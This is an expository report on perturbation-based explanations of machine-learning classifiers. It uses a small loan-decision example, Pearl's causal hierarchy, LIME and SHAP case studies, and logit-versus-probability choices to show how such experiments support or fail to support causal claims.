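# Perturbation-based explanations of machine-learning classifiers and their causal interpretation

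## Classifiers, altered inputs and causal questions

Perturbation-based explanations are methods for finding out why a machine-learning classifier returned a particular result. Someone alters part of the classifier's input, runs the classifier again and measures how much the result changes. If the result changes, the altered part counts as having mattered. People tend to report these findings in causal language, saying that a feature drove the decision or made no difference to it. How far the experiment supports such claims depends on exactly what they altered and on whether the claims are about the classifier or the world outside it.

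A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns a class, or a score for each class. For example, a spam filter takes the words of an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". An instance is one complete input, and features are the variables that describe it. A feature value is the value of a feature in a given instance.

Programmers write few such functions by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the parameters of a flexible formula, often a neural network, until its outputs fit the recorded classes of past cases. Anyone who has the resulting function can compute its value for any input. But a large network may have billions of parameters, and reading them does not tell a person why one applicant got a loan and another did not. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) starts from the observation that a learned classifier may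 be too complex for anyone to see what goes on inside, but its input/output relation, which perturbation methods use, remains available.

### Alice's loan application

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, use a classifier small enough to write out in full. It decides loan applications from four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant is male, is employed, owns property and lives in the city centre. The rule is

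f = accept if and only if employed and (male or owner).

Alice is not male, has a job, rents her flat and lives in the centre. She meets the employment condition but not the other, so f rejects her. Liu and Lorini imagine her asking which of her features led to the decision, which changes would have made a difference, and whether the decision was biased. The obvious experiment is to flip each of her feature values in turn while keeping the others fixed.

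| Input to f | male | employed | owner | centre | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as she applied | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| male flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| employed flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| owner flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| centre flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |

Flipping either gender or ownership turns Alice's rejection into an acceptance, while flipping employment or address leaves it unchanged. Address is not in the rule, so flipping it changes the output for none of the sixteen possible instances. Employment is required for every acceptance, and flipping it makes no difference to Alice only because she already fails the other condition. For an employed man, the same flip would turn acceptance into rejection. A table of single flips therefore describes f only near one instance, and it would be wrong to conclude from Alice's table that employment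 does not matter to this lender.

Flipping is the simplest perturbation. Others blank out part of the input or average over many replacement values. There are several formal definitions of what explains a rejection like Alice's, and all of them raise the question of what it means to call a feature a cause.

### Observing a value and setting it

A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each variable depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if the igniter is pressed, and 0 otherwise. Meat on the grill comes out rare if the flame is at 1 and well done if it is at 3. So if the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed and the knob is at 3, the meat comes out well done.

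Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose someone sets the flame to 1 independently of the gas, using kerosene and a match as the encyclopedia suggests. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the flame no longer depends on it. If someone instead sees a flame of 1 on a grill that nobody has tampered with, the equations imply that the knob is at 1. A variable's value gives information about its causes when it is observed but not when it is set, because the intervention removes the variable's dependence on them.

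The difference can be large. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, but she cannot tell which days. The deficiency raises both her chance of eating a banana that day and her chance of getting a migraine from 10% to 90%. Bananas have no effect on migraines.

Over 1,000 days, Cheryl eats a banana on 180 of the 200 deficient days and on 80 of the other 800, which makes 260 banana days. Migraines follow on 162 of the 180 and on 8 of the 80, so on 170 of the 260 banana days, or about 65%. On days without a banana, the figure is 90 out of 740, or about 12%. Someone who only observed Cheryl would conclude that bananas are a serious hazard.

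If she eats a banana every day, whatever her potassium level, she still has the deficiency on 200 days and gets migraines on 180 of them. She also gets migraines on 80 of the other 800 days, for a total of 260 in 1,000, or 26%. The rate is also 26% if she never eats bananas.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out the notation for this contrast. P(y | x) is the probability of Y = y among cases where X has been seen to equal x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of Y = y when someone sets X to x. With M for migraine and B for banana, P(M = 1 | B = 1) is about 0.65 and P(M = 1 | do(B = 1)) is 0.26. Where a third variable Z affects both X and Y, and nothing else does, Pearl gives the formula

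P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) has the same form, except that it weights each value of Z by P(z | x), its frequency among the cases with X = x. The deficiency is present on 69% of banana days and 20% of all days, and that difference in weights accounts for the whole gap between 65% and 26%. A common cause that produces such a gap is called a confounder.

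The formula is only as reliable as the causal model behind it. Pearl points out that in the three-variable case where X may also affect Y, no data on the three variables could confirm or refute the model, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. But a classifier like Alice's requires no assumption about how the output depends on the inputs, because f is the equation that relates them.

### Three kinds of question

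Pearl sorts questions into three kinds. Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Questions of intervention are about what will happen if someone acts, such as "Will my headache go away if I take aspirin?" Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" A counterfactual query is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

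The three kinds of question form a hierarchy. A model sufficient for counterfactual questions is also sufficient for questions of intervention, and one sufficient for intervention is also sufficient for association, but the reverse does not hold. Past sales data are not enough to predict what doubling the price would do, since customers may react to the new price in ways the records do not cover. A drug trial is not enough to determine how one treated patient would have fared without the drug because, as Pearl explains, nobody can run the same patient through the trial again.

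One can, however, run a classifier again on the same instance. One can ask three questions about f. What share of property owners does f accept? What share of all applicants would f accept if a clerk entered "owner" on every form? Would f have accepted Alice if her form had said "owner"? The last is a counterfactual question, ordinarily the hardest kind to answer, but here it takes only one evaluation of f. The table above shows that the answer is yes. One evaluation is enough because f is deterministic and all of Alice's inputs are on record, so nothing hidden could have differed between the two runs.

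Liu and Lorini write that a classifier is a simple causal system in which the only dependencies run from the inputs to the output, and that problems such as telling correlation from causation do not emerge in their setting. That seems right for flips of a single instance, but it no longer holds once someone computes averages over a population. Suppose that applicants who live in the centre own property less often than other applicants. Then f will accept a smaller share of them, although address has no influence on f. Association and intervention therefore differ for Alice's lender, as they did for Cheryl's bananas. This matters for any method that fills in missing features from data about real applicants.

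### The form, the flat and the repayment

So far "ownership" has meant a 0 or a 1 fed into f, but it also means owning a home. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write X̃ for the true feature of the object and X for the corresponding value that goes into the algorithm. Here, X̃ is called the real-world attribute and X the model input. In ordinary use the two coincide, so the distinction is easy to forget, but a perturbation separates them. When an analyst changes a 0 to a 1 in a copy of Alice's form, the model input changes but whether she owns a home does not.

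The model output is likewise distinct from the true outcome. The output is what f returns, here "accept" or "reject", and the true outcome is the fact that the output is supposed to track, here presumably whether Alice would repay. Janzing and colleagues insist that the Y in their analysis is the system's output and not a property of the external world, where they add that the causal arrows may even run the other way. For example, a medical classifier takes symptoms as inputs and returns a disease, so the symptom entry is a cause of the diagnosis, although in the patient the disease causes the symptom. Bringing down the fever therefore does not cure the infection, even though deleting "fever" from the record may change the diagnosis.

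Given both distinctions, "lack of ownership caused the rejection" can mean several different things.

| What changes | Effect in question | Question about Alice | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry "owner" | Output of f | Would f accept her form with a 1 in place of the 0? | One run of f |
| Owning a home | Output of f | Would f accept her if she bought a flat and applied again? | f, plus a causal model of what the purchase would change |
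| Owning a home | Repayment | Would owning make her likelier to repay? | A causal model of repayment |

Flipping the entry shows only how changing that entry affects f's output. Suppose the only flat Alice can afford is so far out that she has to give up her job. Her new form lists her as not male, not employed, an owner and not in the centre, and f rejects it. Although the experiment on the old form was sound, "buy a flat and you will get the loan" would have been bad advice, because buying a flat changes more than one entry.

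Running f on any number of altered forms cannot show whether owning a flat would help Alice repay, because f would return the same outputs whether or not it would help. People with wealthy parents may be likelier both to own property and to repay. In that case, ownership and repayment go together much as bananas and migraines did, and giving Alice a flat might do little for her ability to pay. Or ownership may itself help, since an owner pays no rent.

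*FADO* (2026), which presents a method for estimating causal effects directly, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines predictive attribution as identifying which features a model uses, and causal attribution as identifying which features a user should intervene on. It uses five small causal models to show how the two can disagree.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, also separates the predictive model f from the causal model of the world, and sorts questions by their target. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the world, questions about internal architecture or feature weights concern the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns the decision. The sorting is useful, but some questions have more than one target. Alice's lender accepts every employed man but only those employed women who own property, so if most of its successful applicants are male, f itself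 is part of the explanation. Alice's question about changing her rejection also concerns the world, because she has to change something about her life, not just edit a form.

Karimi argues that explanation needs the true causal model of the system, and blames the field's disorder on its failure to look for one. Janzing and colleagues say that the only causal knowledge they need for their purpose is that the inputs cause the output. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears when each claim is matched to its row of the table. One needs only f to learn what f does with an altered entry, but one needs causal knowledge of the world to advise Alice or to say anything about repayment.

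### One experiment under several names

Researchers agree on the outputs in Alice's table but use different names for the experiment. Liu and Lorini treat "perturbation", "intervention" and "manipulation" as synonyms and call the variety of terms "unfortunate". *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) says that a range of methods "construct interventions", including removal-based Shapley methods, which score each feature by the average effect of including it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies perturbation under counterfactual explanation. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* combines the two terms as "counterfactual interventions".

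One 2026 paper describes Shapley methods as performing interventions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) holds that most attribution methods, which score each feature's share in one output, compute associational quantities. It adds that these quantities become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. *FADO* likewise describes SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, as based on association.

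Some of this variation in wording is harmless, but some of it obscures a real difference in what the variables represent. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) models a classifier as a causal system of depth two, in which the features determine the output and do not influence one another, but warns that this independence is only an approximation for tabular data. If the variables are entries on a form, correlations between them in real life hardly matter, because an analyst can set each entry separately. The warning matters if the variables represent applicants' actual attributes, or if the method uses probabilities over real applicants.

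Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same problem in research on the internal workings of language models, where a word such as "feature" can refer to different quantities and different interventions from one paper to the next. They add that, under Pearl's hierarchy, evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next level up. To apply this rule to a perturbation experiment, readers must know which level of evidence it provides, and different researchers have placed such experiments at each of the three levels.

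## What the words instance, feature and output refer to

Liu and Lorini call an input of a classifier an instance, which assigns a value to each of the classifier's "variables/features/factors". They call the outputs "classifications/predictions/decisions", and note in a footnote that they use the alternatives as synonyms. They have reason not to distinguish these terms, since they regard a classifier as a simple causal system with two layers, the inputs and the output.

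The words "instance", "feature" and "output" have little room to be ambiguous for Alice's lender, because its classifier has four fixed yes-or-no inputs and returns one of two classes. But other researchers use the same words for things that are not interchangeable. *Glossary of Terms* (Kohavi and Provost, 1998) sets out the standard machine-learning vocabulary of the time. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) uses logic programs to search for changes that alter a classifier's output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework and lists the quantities they explain. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) studies LIME, a method that hides parts of an input at random and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. *SHAP-based Explanations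 are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studies SHAP.

| Term | Source | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Kohavi and Provost | An object in the world | It stays the same instance when someone edits its record |
| Instance | Liu and Lorini | A full assignment of values to the variables | Changing any value gives a different instance |
| Instance ("entity") | Bertossi | An object, represented directly as its record | An altered record is both a new entity and a version of the old one |
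| Feature | Kohavi and Provost | A variable together with its value, such as "colour is blue" | Claims about it concern only instances with that value |
| Feature | Covert and colleagues | An input variable, such as a patient's age | Claims about it can cover every age |
| Feature | Telnoff and colleagues | A region of an image, switched on or off | Redrawing the regions changes what can receive a score |
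| Feature | Hwang and colleagues | A "player" in a game, in practice a column of encoded data | Encoding the data differently changes the scores |
| Feature | Joshi and colleagues | A subspace of a network's internal representation | Nobody can test it without access to the network's interior |
| Output | Liu and Lorini | A class | Only a change of class counts as an effect |
| Output | *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | With several classes, the raw score for one of them | An effect can appear although no probability changes |
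| Output | Covert and colleagues | A prediction, a function of it, or a measure of error | The same removal can look large or small, helpful or harmful |

### The record and the person

Kohavi and Provost define an instance as "a single object of the world" and give "example", "case" and "record" as other names for it. But their entry for "record" points to "feature vector", which is a list describing an instance, so "record" names both the object and its description. This matters little when each object has one fixed description, such as an applicant's form, but a perturbation changes the form without changing the applicant.

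Bertossi first distinguishes an entity, such as a person, from its record. A feature is a function that takes an entity and returns a value, and the record lists the values of all the features for one entity. He then identifies the entity with its record, "with a bit of abuse of notation". In one of his examples, a classifier decides whether the weather is right for tennis. It returns yes for a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind, and no when he changes the humidity to high. He calls the altered record both "a new entity" and "a counterfactual version" of the original. The experiment compares two days if the record is a new entity, but if it is a version of the original, the experiment concerns what the output for the same day would have been had the humidity been high.

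*An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) identifies records in two ways within a single example. A table lists the eight possible records for three yes-or-no features and names them e1 to e8. The record e1 is (0, 1, 1), with output 1. Changing its middle value gives (0, 0, 1), which the table names e7, with output 0. But the program that searches for such changes keeps the identifier e1 on the altered record and marks it as having undergone an intervention. The classifier returns 0 under either name because it receives only the values.

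Suppose another applicant, Beth, is a woman with a job who owns a flat in the centre. Her form is identical to a copy of Alice's form with "owner" changed from 0 to 1. Running f on either form is the same computation, so if f accepts Beth's form, it would also accept the altered copy of Alice's. This conclusion is only about f, so it doesn't justify inferring that Alice, if she were an owner, would be like Beth in other ways, such as her savings or her chance of repaying.

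If an instance is a full assignment of values, changing one value gives a different instance, so something other than the instance has to stay the same through the change. In Liu and Lorini's logic, a set of features stays the same. Their formula [X]φ is true of an instance s if φ is true of every instance in the model that has the same values as s for all the features in X. This definition compares instances already in the model and doesn't change any of them.

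This leads to an odd result when the model leaves some instances out, which Liu and Lorini allow, giving the example of a rule that excludes anyone who is both male and pregnant. If a man's record says "not pregnant" and X contains every feature except pregnancy, the only instance in the model that agrees with his on X is his own. He then trivially receives his class "necessarily", with the other features held equal, so pregnancy counts as making no difference to him. But a programmer can still enter both "male" and "pregnant" and run the classifier, which may well return another class. The claim that pregnancy makes no difference to this man's result is therefore true if instances are possible people, but may be false if they are possible inputs.

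### A variable, its value and its encoding

Kohavi and Provost call colour an attribute and "colour is blue" a feature, but they acknowledge that some authors use "feature" for the attribute itself, as this report does. The difference affects what an explanation means. "Employment matters to this lender" is a statement about a variable, and it is true because flipping that entry changes the output for some applicants. "Alice was rejected because she has a job" is about a value. Since f never accepts anyone without a job, that statement is false. A reader could interpret a chart's score for "employment" either way.

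Bertossi avoids the ambiguity by giving scores to the feature values in a particular record. Liu and Lorini use synonyms, but they also distinguish a feature from its value, with one notation for the variable "owner" and another for the proposition that it has the value 1. They need the second notation to write an explanation such as "not male and not an owner", which names two values.

Explanation scores can also depend on how the data table stores a variable. Kohavi and Provost observe that regrouping an attribute's values, or turning an attribute with many values into several yes-or-no attributes, does not change the set of features in their sense, since a feature such as "colour is blue" can be expressed in either table. It does change the columns, however, and explanation methods usually score columns. Hwang and colleagues give the example of smoking stored in two columns, "smoker =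 yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation of a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer may credit the same fact twice, through the 0 in the first column and the 1 in the second. Their remedy, which they use for race, is to add up the scores of all the columns that encode one variable. Even then, altering only one of the two smoking columns creates the record of a person who both smokes and does not smoke, or who does neither.

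Their main experiments concern age. In one, they used SHAP to explain a classifier's prediction of whether a person in a dataset of American census records earns more than $50,000. When the input contained the person's exact age, SHAP gave age a weight of 0.99 and ranked it first among the features. They then divided the range of ages into twelve intervals of equal width and replaced each exact age with the median age of its interval. The weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth, although they had changed neither the classifier nor the SHAP software. The input still described the same person, but it was not strictly the same input, since the median may differ from the person's real age by a few years.

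Hwang and colleagues explain the effect with an invented applicant, Ann, who is 30. In the lender's data, an age of 30 is unusually low, while "under 50" is typical. SHAP compares Ann's value with other people's, so describing her as "under 50" leaves less contrast to explain. They also found that putting White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could bring the importance of race close to zero. After this merger, swapping one group for the other does not change the record, so no perturbation of the record can reveal a difference in treatment between them.

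They present this as an attack in which a lender who fears a discrimination claim chooses an encoding that makes age look unimportant. The danger is real, but an honest analyst also has to choose an encoding, because the importance of age depends on which ages the method can tell apart. An auditor who wants to know whether 30-year-olds fare worse than 45-year-olds needs an encoding that separates them, and should distrust any score for "age" reported without a description of the encoding.

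### One image divided several ways

In a table of loan applications, each column can serve as a feature. An image consists of pixels, and a single pixel seldom affects the classifier's output, so most methods group pixels into regions and hide a whole region at a time. The choice of regions can determine which parts of the image appear to be causes.

In a small example, the image has three rows and three columns of pixels. The middle column is black and the other six pixels are white. The classifier returns "bar" if at least two pixels in the middle column are black, and "no bar" otherwise. The analyst hides part of the image by painting it white.

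The table below shows, for each way of dividing the image, whether hiding a part on its own changes the class, and each part's LIME-style score. To compute the scores, the analyst hides every possible combination of parts and counts "bar" as 1 and "no bar" as 0. A part's score is the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. LIME's linear formula gives the same number when every combination occurs once and all have equal weight.

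| Division | Parts whose removal changes the class | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nine pixels | None | 1/2 for each black pixel, 0 for the rest |
| Three columns | The middle column | 0, 1, 0 |
| Three rows | None | 1/2 for each row |
| Top two rows together, and the bottom row | The top two rows | 1 for the top, 0 for the bottom |

If the parts are pixels or rows, removing them one at a time suggests that nothing in the image matters. If the parts are columns, the middle column is the whole cause. If the analyst cuts the image below the second row, the top part is the whole cause and the bottom row is irrelevant. When all three rows can vary separately, the bottom row scores 1/2, the same as the others. Its score drops to 0 when the top two rows are joined, because their two black pixels then appear and disappear together and the third pixel never decides the outcome.

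All of these results are true of the same classifier and image. They differ because each division into regions lets the analyst hide only certain sets of pixels. Someone who tried all 512 subsets of the nine pixels would obtain every result in the table and would not need regions. But even for a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits, so analysts have to restrict the search, and they do this by dividing the image into regions.

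*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes how LIME does this in practice. The software divides the image into patches, called superpixels, and greys out random sets of them. By default it makes 50 patches and 1,000 altered images. It then gives every pixel the score of its patch, producing a map at the full resolution of the image even though it never altered any pixel by itself.

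The division matters less in some cases. If a classifier's output were a weighted sum of the pixels, hiding a region would change the output by exactly the sum of the changes from hiding its pixels one by one. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, find something similar for LIME. When the number of altered images is large, LIME's score for a region resembles the sum of the region's pixel scores from integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel as the image changes gradually from a blank one to the real one. But such sums become unreliable when the output depends on combinations of pixels. In the small image above, any two black pixels are enough, and the pixel scores in the middle column add up to 3/2 while the column itself scores 1.

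Telnoff and colleagues measured how much the division matters on real documents. They trained an image-recognition network on 320,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, then used LIME to explain its results for three categories that look alike (invoices, budgets and forms). Using the same network throughout, they compared two standard superpixel algorithms (Quickshift and SLIC), boxes drawn around the text, and regular grids. One of their measures was how well the ranking of the regions agreed between repeated runs with different random masks. On this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, Quickshift scored 0.43, SLIC 0.79, the text boxes 0.93 and a four-by-four grid 0.98.

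Some of that gap probably comes from the number of regions rather than how well they fit the page, because fewer regions mean fewer scores to estimate. A four-by-four grid, which ignores the layout, gave the most stable rankings. Agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.62 as the researchers cut the space around the text boxes into smaller and smaller pieces.

Many pages in this dataset carry printed identification codes, which classifiers can use as a shortcut instead of learning what an invoice looks like. LIME could single out a code when a text box enclosed it as one unit, but superpixels often obscured it. The network relied on the codes equally in both cases, but LIME can report a code as a cause only if the way the page is divided makes it a candidate. Telnoff and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the division as part of the explanation method, and write that changing it "changes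 the explanation problem itself".

It is harder to say which division is best. Telnoff and colleagues also tested how quickly the network's score recovered when they revealed the regions of a hidden page in order of importance. Text boxes alone reached 0.76, but adding the rest of the page as one extra region reduced the figure to 0.18. These figures are a weak basis for ranking the divisions, because the test reveals the same regions that LIME has scored and so differs from one division to the next.

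*Beyond Pixels* (2024) illustrates the same dependence with a picture of a dog playing a guitar, for which LIME gives different explanations under different segmentations. It proposes letting users adjust how fine the regions are, so that they can ask about a whole object or its parts. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divided images into between 5 and 40 regions and found that the effect of hiding a region by painting it in its mean colour also depended on how fine the division was. In the extreme case, where every region is a single pixel, painting a region in its mean colour changes nothing.

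Text raises the same issue. A language model receives tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Suppose a classifier of customer reviews receives "I was unhappy with the service", with "un" and "happy" as separate tokens. Deleting the token "un" makes the review positive, while deleting the word "unhappy" leaves a sentence that expresses no opinion. Only an explanation that uses tokens as features, rather than words, can attribute the review's negativity to "un".

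### Features inside a network

Researchers who study the interior of neural networks use "feature" for something that lies between the input and the output. As a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. In an appendix on the meanings of the word, Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of object that it can refer to in this research:

- a neuron, which is a single number in the list, though many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts
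- a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations that varies with some property of interest
- a dictionary element, which is one of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few components at a time
- a component of a circuit, which is a part of the network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour.

They believe that this variety reflects real disagreement about the right level at which to study a network. They define a feature geometrically, as any subspace of the representation, and require separate evidence that it means anything to people. In the neighbouring field of causal representation learning, the corresponding objects are not parts of the network, as neurons are, but hidden factors in the world that generated the input, such as the position of the lamp in a photographed room.

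Even when two definitions of a feature both refer to the network, they can give opposite answers about whether the feature matters. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1), and the network's score is the first minus the second, which is 2. If the feature is the first neuron, removing it means setting that neuron to zero. The activations become (0, 1) and the score falls to −1, so the feature matters. If the feature is instead the direction in which both neurons rise equally, removing it subtracts 2 from each activation. The activations become (1, −1) and the score is still 2, so the feature does not matter. Two researchers who use these different definitions might both call their feature "politeness" because it is large when the input is polite. They will then seem to contradict each other about politeness.

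Researchers use dictionary elements because they suspect that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another, so some elements of a larger dictionary must overlap, and removing one tends to disturb others. A finding about a neuron or a direction may also depend on altered activations that no input to the network could produce, whereas every altered loan form is at least a possible input to f.

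### Class, probability, logit and loss

Alice's lender returns a class and nothing else. Most modern classifiers first compute a score, and Kohavi and Provost already describe classifiers whose scores someone has to compare with a threshold to obtain a class. With two classes, the score is often a logit t, which can be any number, and the probability of class 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logit is also the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability threshold of 0.5 is the same as a logit threshold of 0.

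Covert and colleagues find that existing methods explain several different quantities. Many explain the prediction for one instance, and some of these use the log-odds instead of the probability. Others explain the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. A common loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the true class.

| Quantity explained | Instance A | Instance B |
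|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 → 2 | 1 → −1 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.982 → 0.881 | 0.731 → 0.269 |
| Class, with the threshold at 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Class, with the threshold at 0.9 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Loss, if the true class is 1 | 0.018 → 0.127 | 0.313 → 1.313 |
| Loss, if the true class is 0 | 4.018 → 2.127 | 1.313 → 0.313 |

On the logit scale, the feature has the same effect in both instances, because the odds fall to about a seventh of their original value in each. On the probability scale, its effect is more than four times as large in B as in A. With the usual threshold, it changes the predicted class only in B.

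A threshold of 0.9 reverses that last pair of answers. Kohavi and Provost mention that the threshold can reflect the costs and benefits of the decision, so a bank might raise it after a bad year without retraining the classifier. The explanations of its decisions would change but those of its scores would not, so "prediction" and "decision" would no longer mean the same thing.

With two classes, the probability always rises with the logit, so if an analyst hides one feature at a time in a single instance, both scales put the effects in the same order. The scales can disagree when the analyst compares instances or divides the output into shares. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes the DeepLIFT method, gives an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both features start at zero, where the probability is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is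 0, the probability is almost 1, and x₁ receives all of the increase of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, and each receives 0.25, so the share of x₁ has halved even though its value has doubled. DeepLIFT explains the logit to avoid this.

With more than two classes, the word "logit" becomes ambiguous, because people also use it for the raw score z that the classifier computes for each class. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by dividing e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes. Adding the same number t to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^t cancels. A raw score on its own is therefore not the logarithm of any odds.

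Raw scores and probabilities can rank the regions of an image differently. Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives an image of a cat and a dog raw scores of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so that the probability of "cat" is 0.731. Hiding one region lowers both scores by 1, and hiding a second lowers only the "cat" score, by 0.5. By the raw "cat" score, the first region matters twice as much. But hiding it leaves the probability unchanged, while hiding the second reduces it to 0.622.

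*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two networks can return the same probabilities for every input near a given one but have very different raw scores, so maps based on the raw scores will differ. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network to add the same number, which depends on one corner of the image, to every raw score. The probabilities and the maps based on them stay the same, but the maps based on raw scores, which are meant to show where the football is, become badly distorted.

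Researchers have not settled on one convention. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) states that attribution methods "lack a clear distinction" between the two kinds of output. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still calls the choice debated and favours probabilities, because raw scores can highlight a region that belongs to another class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adopts the raw score as part of its notation. The objections to each output are compatible. Critics of probabilities object that they flatten out near 0 and 1, while critics of raw scores object that a part common to all classes has no effect on the result. The log-odds of one class against the rest, calculated from the probability, avoids both problems. In the example of the cat and the dog, it stays at 1 when the analyst hides the first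 region and falls to 0.5 when the analyst hides the other. The DeepLIFT paper offers a similar remedy, normalising the contributions across the classes.

Unlike all of these, loss depends on the true outcome. In both instances in the table above, hiding the feature lowers the probability of class 1, which makes the prediction worse if the true class is 1 and better if it is 0. A method that explains the loss therefore measures whether a feature improved the prediction, rather than whether it influenced the classifier.

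Explaining a classifier's outputs and explaining its accuracy can give different results about the role of gender, which matters for fairness. Suppose that among employed applicants without property, half of the men and half of the women would repay a loan. Alice's lender accepts the men and rejects the women, so it is right about half of each group. If it treated all of them as men, it would accept everyone and still be right half the time. An explanation of its outputs would show that gender decides the result for every one of these applicants. An explanation of its accuracy, averaged over the population, would give gender a score of zero, and someone who saw only that score could wrongly conclude that the lender ignores gender.

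Nobody can calculate the loss for an applicant such as Alice. She did not get the loan, so there is no record of whether she would have repaid it. Covert and colleagues also describe methods that measure loss against the classifier's full output instead of the true outcome. These methods work for Alice, but they identify which features are enough to reproduce her rejection, whether or not it was a mistake.

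### Where two layers are enough

Two words are interchangeable in a claim if swapping them doesn't change the experiment that would test it. "Instance", "example" and "data point" are usually interchangeable, and so are "variable" and "factor". "Pixel" and "region" are not, because the analyst has to hide different things. "Probability" and "class" are not either, because the analyst has to measure different things. "Prediction" and "decision" are interchangeable for Alice's lender but not for the bank that raises its threshold.

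The argument from two layers explains why so many pairs of words pass in the setting of Liu and Lorini, where the list of inputs is fixed and the only output is a class, but it does not show that two layers alone are enough. The classifier of the three-by-three image fits their definition, since it has nine yes-or-no inputs and returns one of two classes, but hiding rows and hiding columns gave different answers. Liu and Lorini could correctly reply that only the pixels are real inputs, that a "region" is shorthand for a set of pixels, and that their logic can express the result of hiding any set of pixels at once. But somebody still has to say which sets were hidden, and a report that "the bottom of the image made no difference" leaves that out.

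Liu and Lorini point out one limit of the argument. They describe feed-forward neural networks as a special kind of classifier system, but later contrast classifier systems with neural networks, which contain intermediate variables. Both statements can be true, because the same network has only two layers, input and output, for someone who can only change its input and read its output, but many more for someone who can set a neuron to zero.

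## How inputs are altered and how the effects are summarised

To test whether the bottom row of an image matters, an analyst paints something over it, because few classifiers accept an input with a piece missing. Alice's lender, for example, has decisions only for forms that give all four entries (gender, job, property and address). A perturbation method therefore needs a rule for what to put in the gap, as well as a way to turn the resulting outputs into an explanation.

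Covert and colleagues describe each of the 26 methods in their framework by three choices:

- how the method removes features, for example by setting them to zero or by drawing random replacements
- which behaviour of the classifier it examines, such as the score for one class or the error over a whole dataset
- how it summarises each feature's influence, for example by removing features one at a time.

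Let D be the set of all features and S the subset that the analyst leaves in place. The removal rule and the behaviour determine a number u(S) for every S, such as the score for "cat" when only the regions in S are visible. An image divided into 49 regions has more than 500 trillion such subsets. The summary reduces the values u(S) to one score per feature or a short list of important features.

An analyst can combine any removal rule with any summary. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) arranged the methods in a grid, with removal rules down the side and summaries across the top. They observed that every empty cell is a viable new method, and in the longer version they built and compared more than 60 new combinations. Two methods may disagree about an image only because they replace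 the removed parts differently or average the effects differently.

### Five methods, step by step

The small image with a black middle column is a convenient test for the image methods. Its classifier labels it a "bar" (1) as long as two of the three middle pixels stay black.

Occlusion is the simplest method. The analyst covers one region with a constant value, usually zero, runs the classifier, and subtracts the new score from the original one. Then the analyst uncovers that region and moves on to the next. The score of region i is

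a_i = u(D) − u(D without i).

The method takes one run per region. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) uses a seven-by-seven grid, which takes 49 runs per image. In the small image, covering a single pixel never changes the result, so every pixel scores 0.

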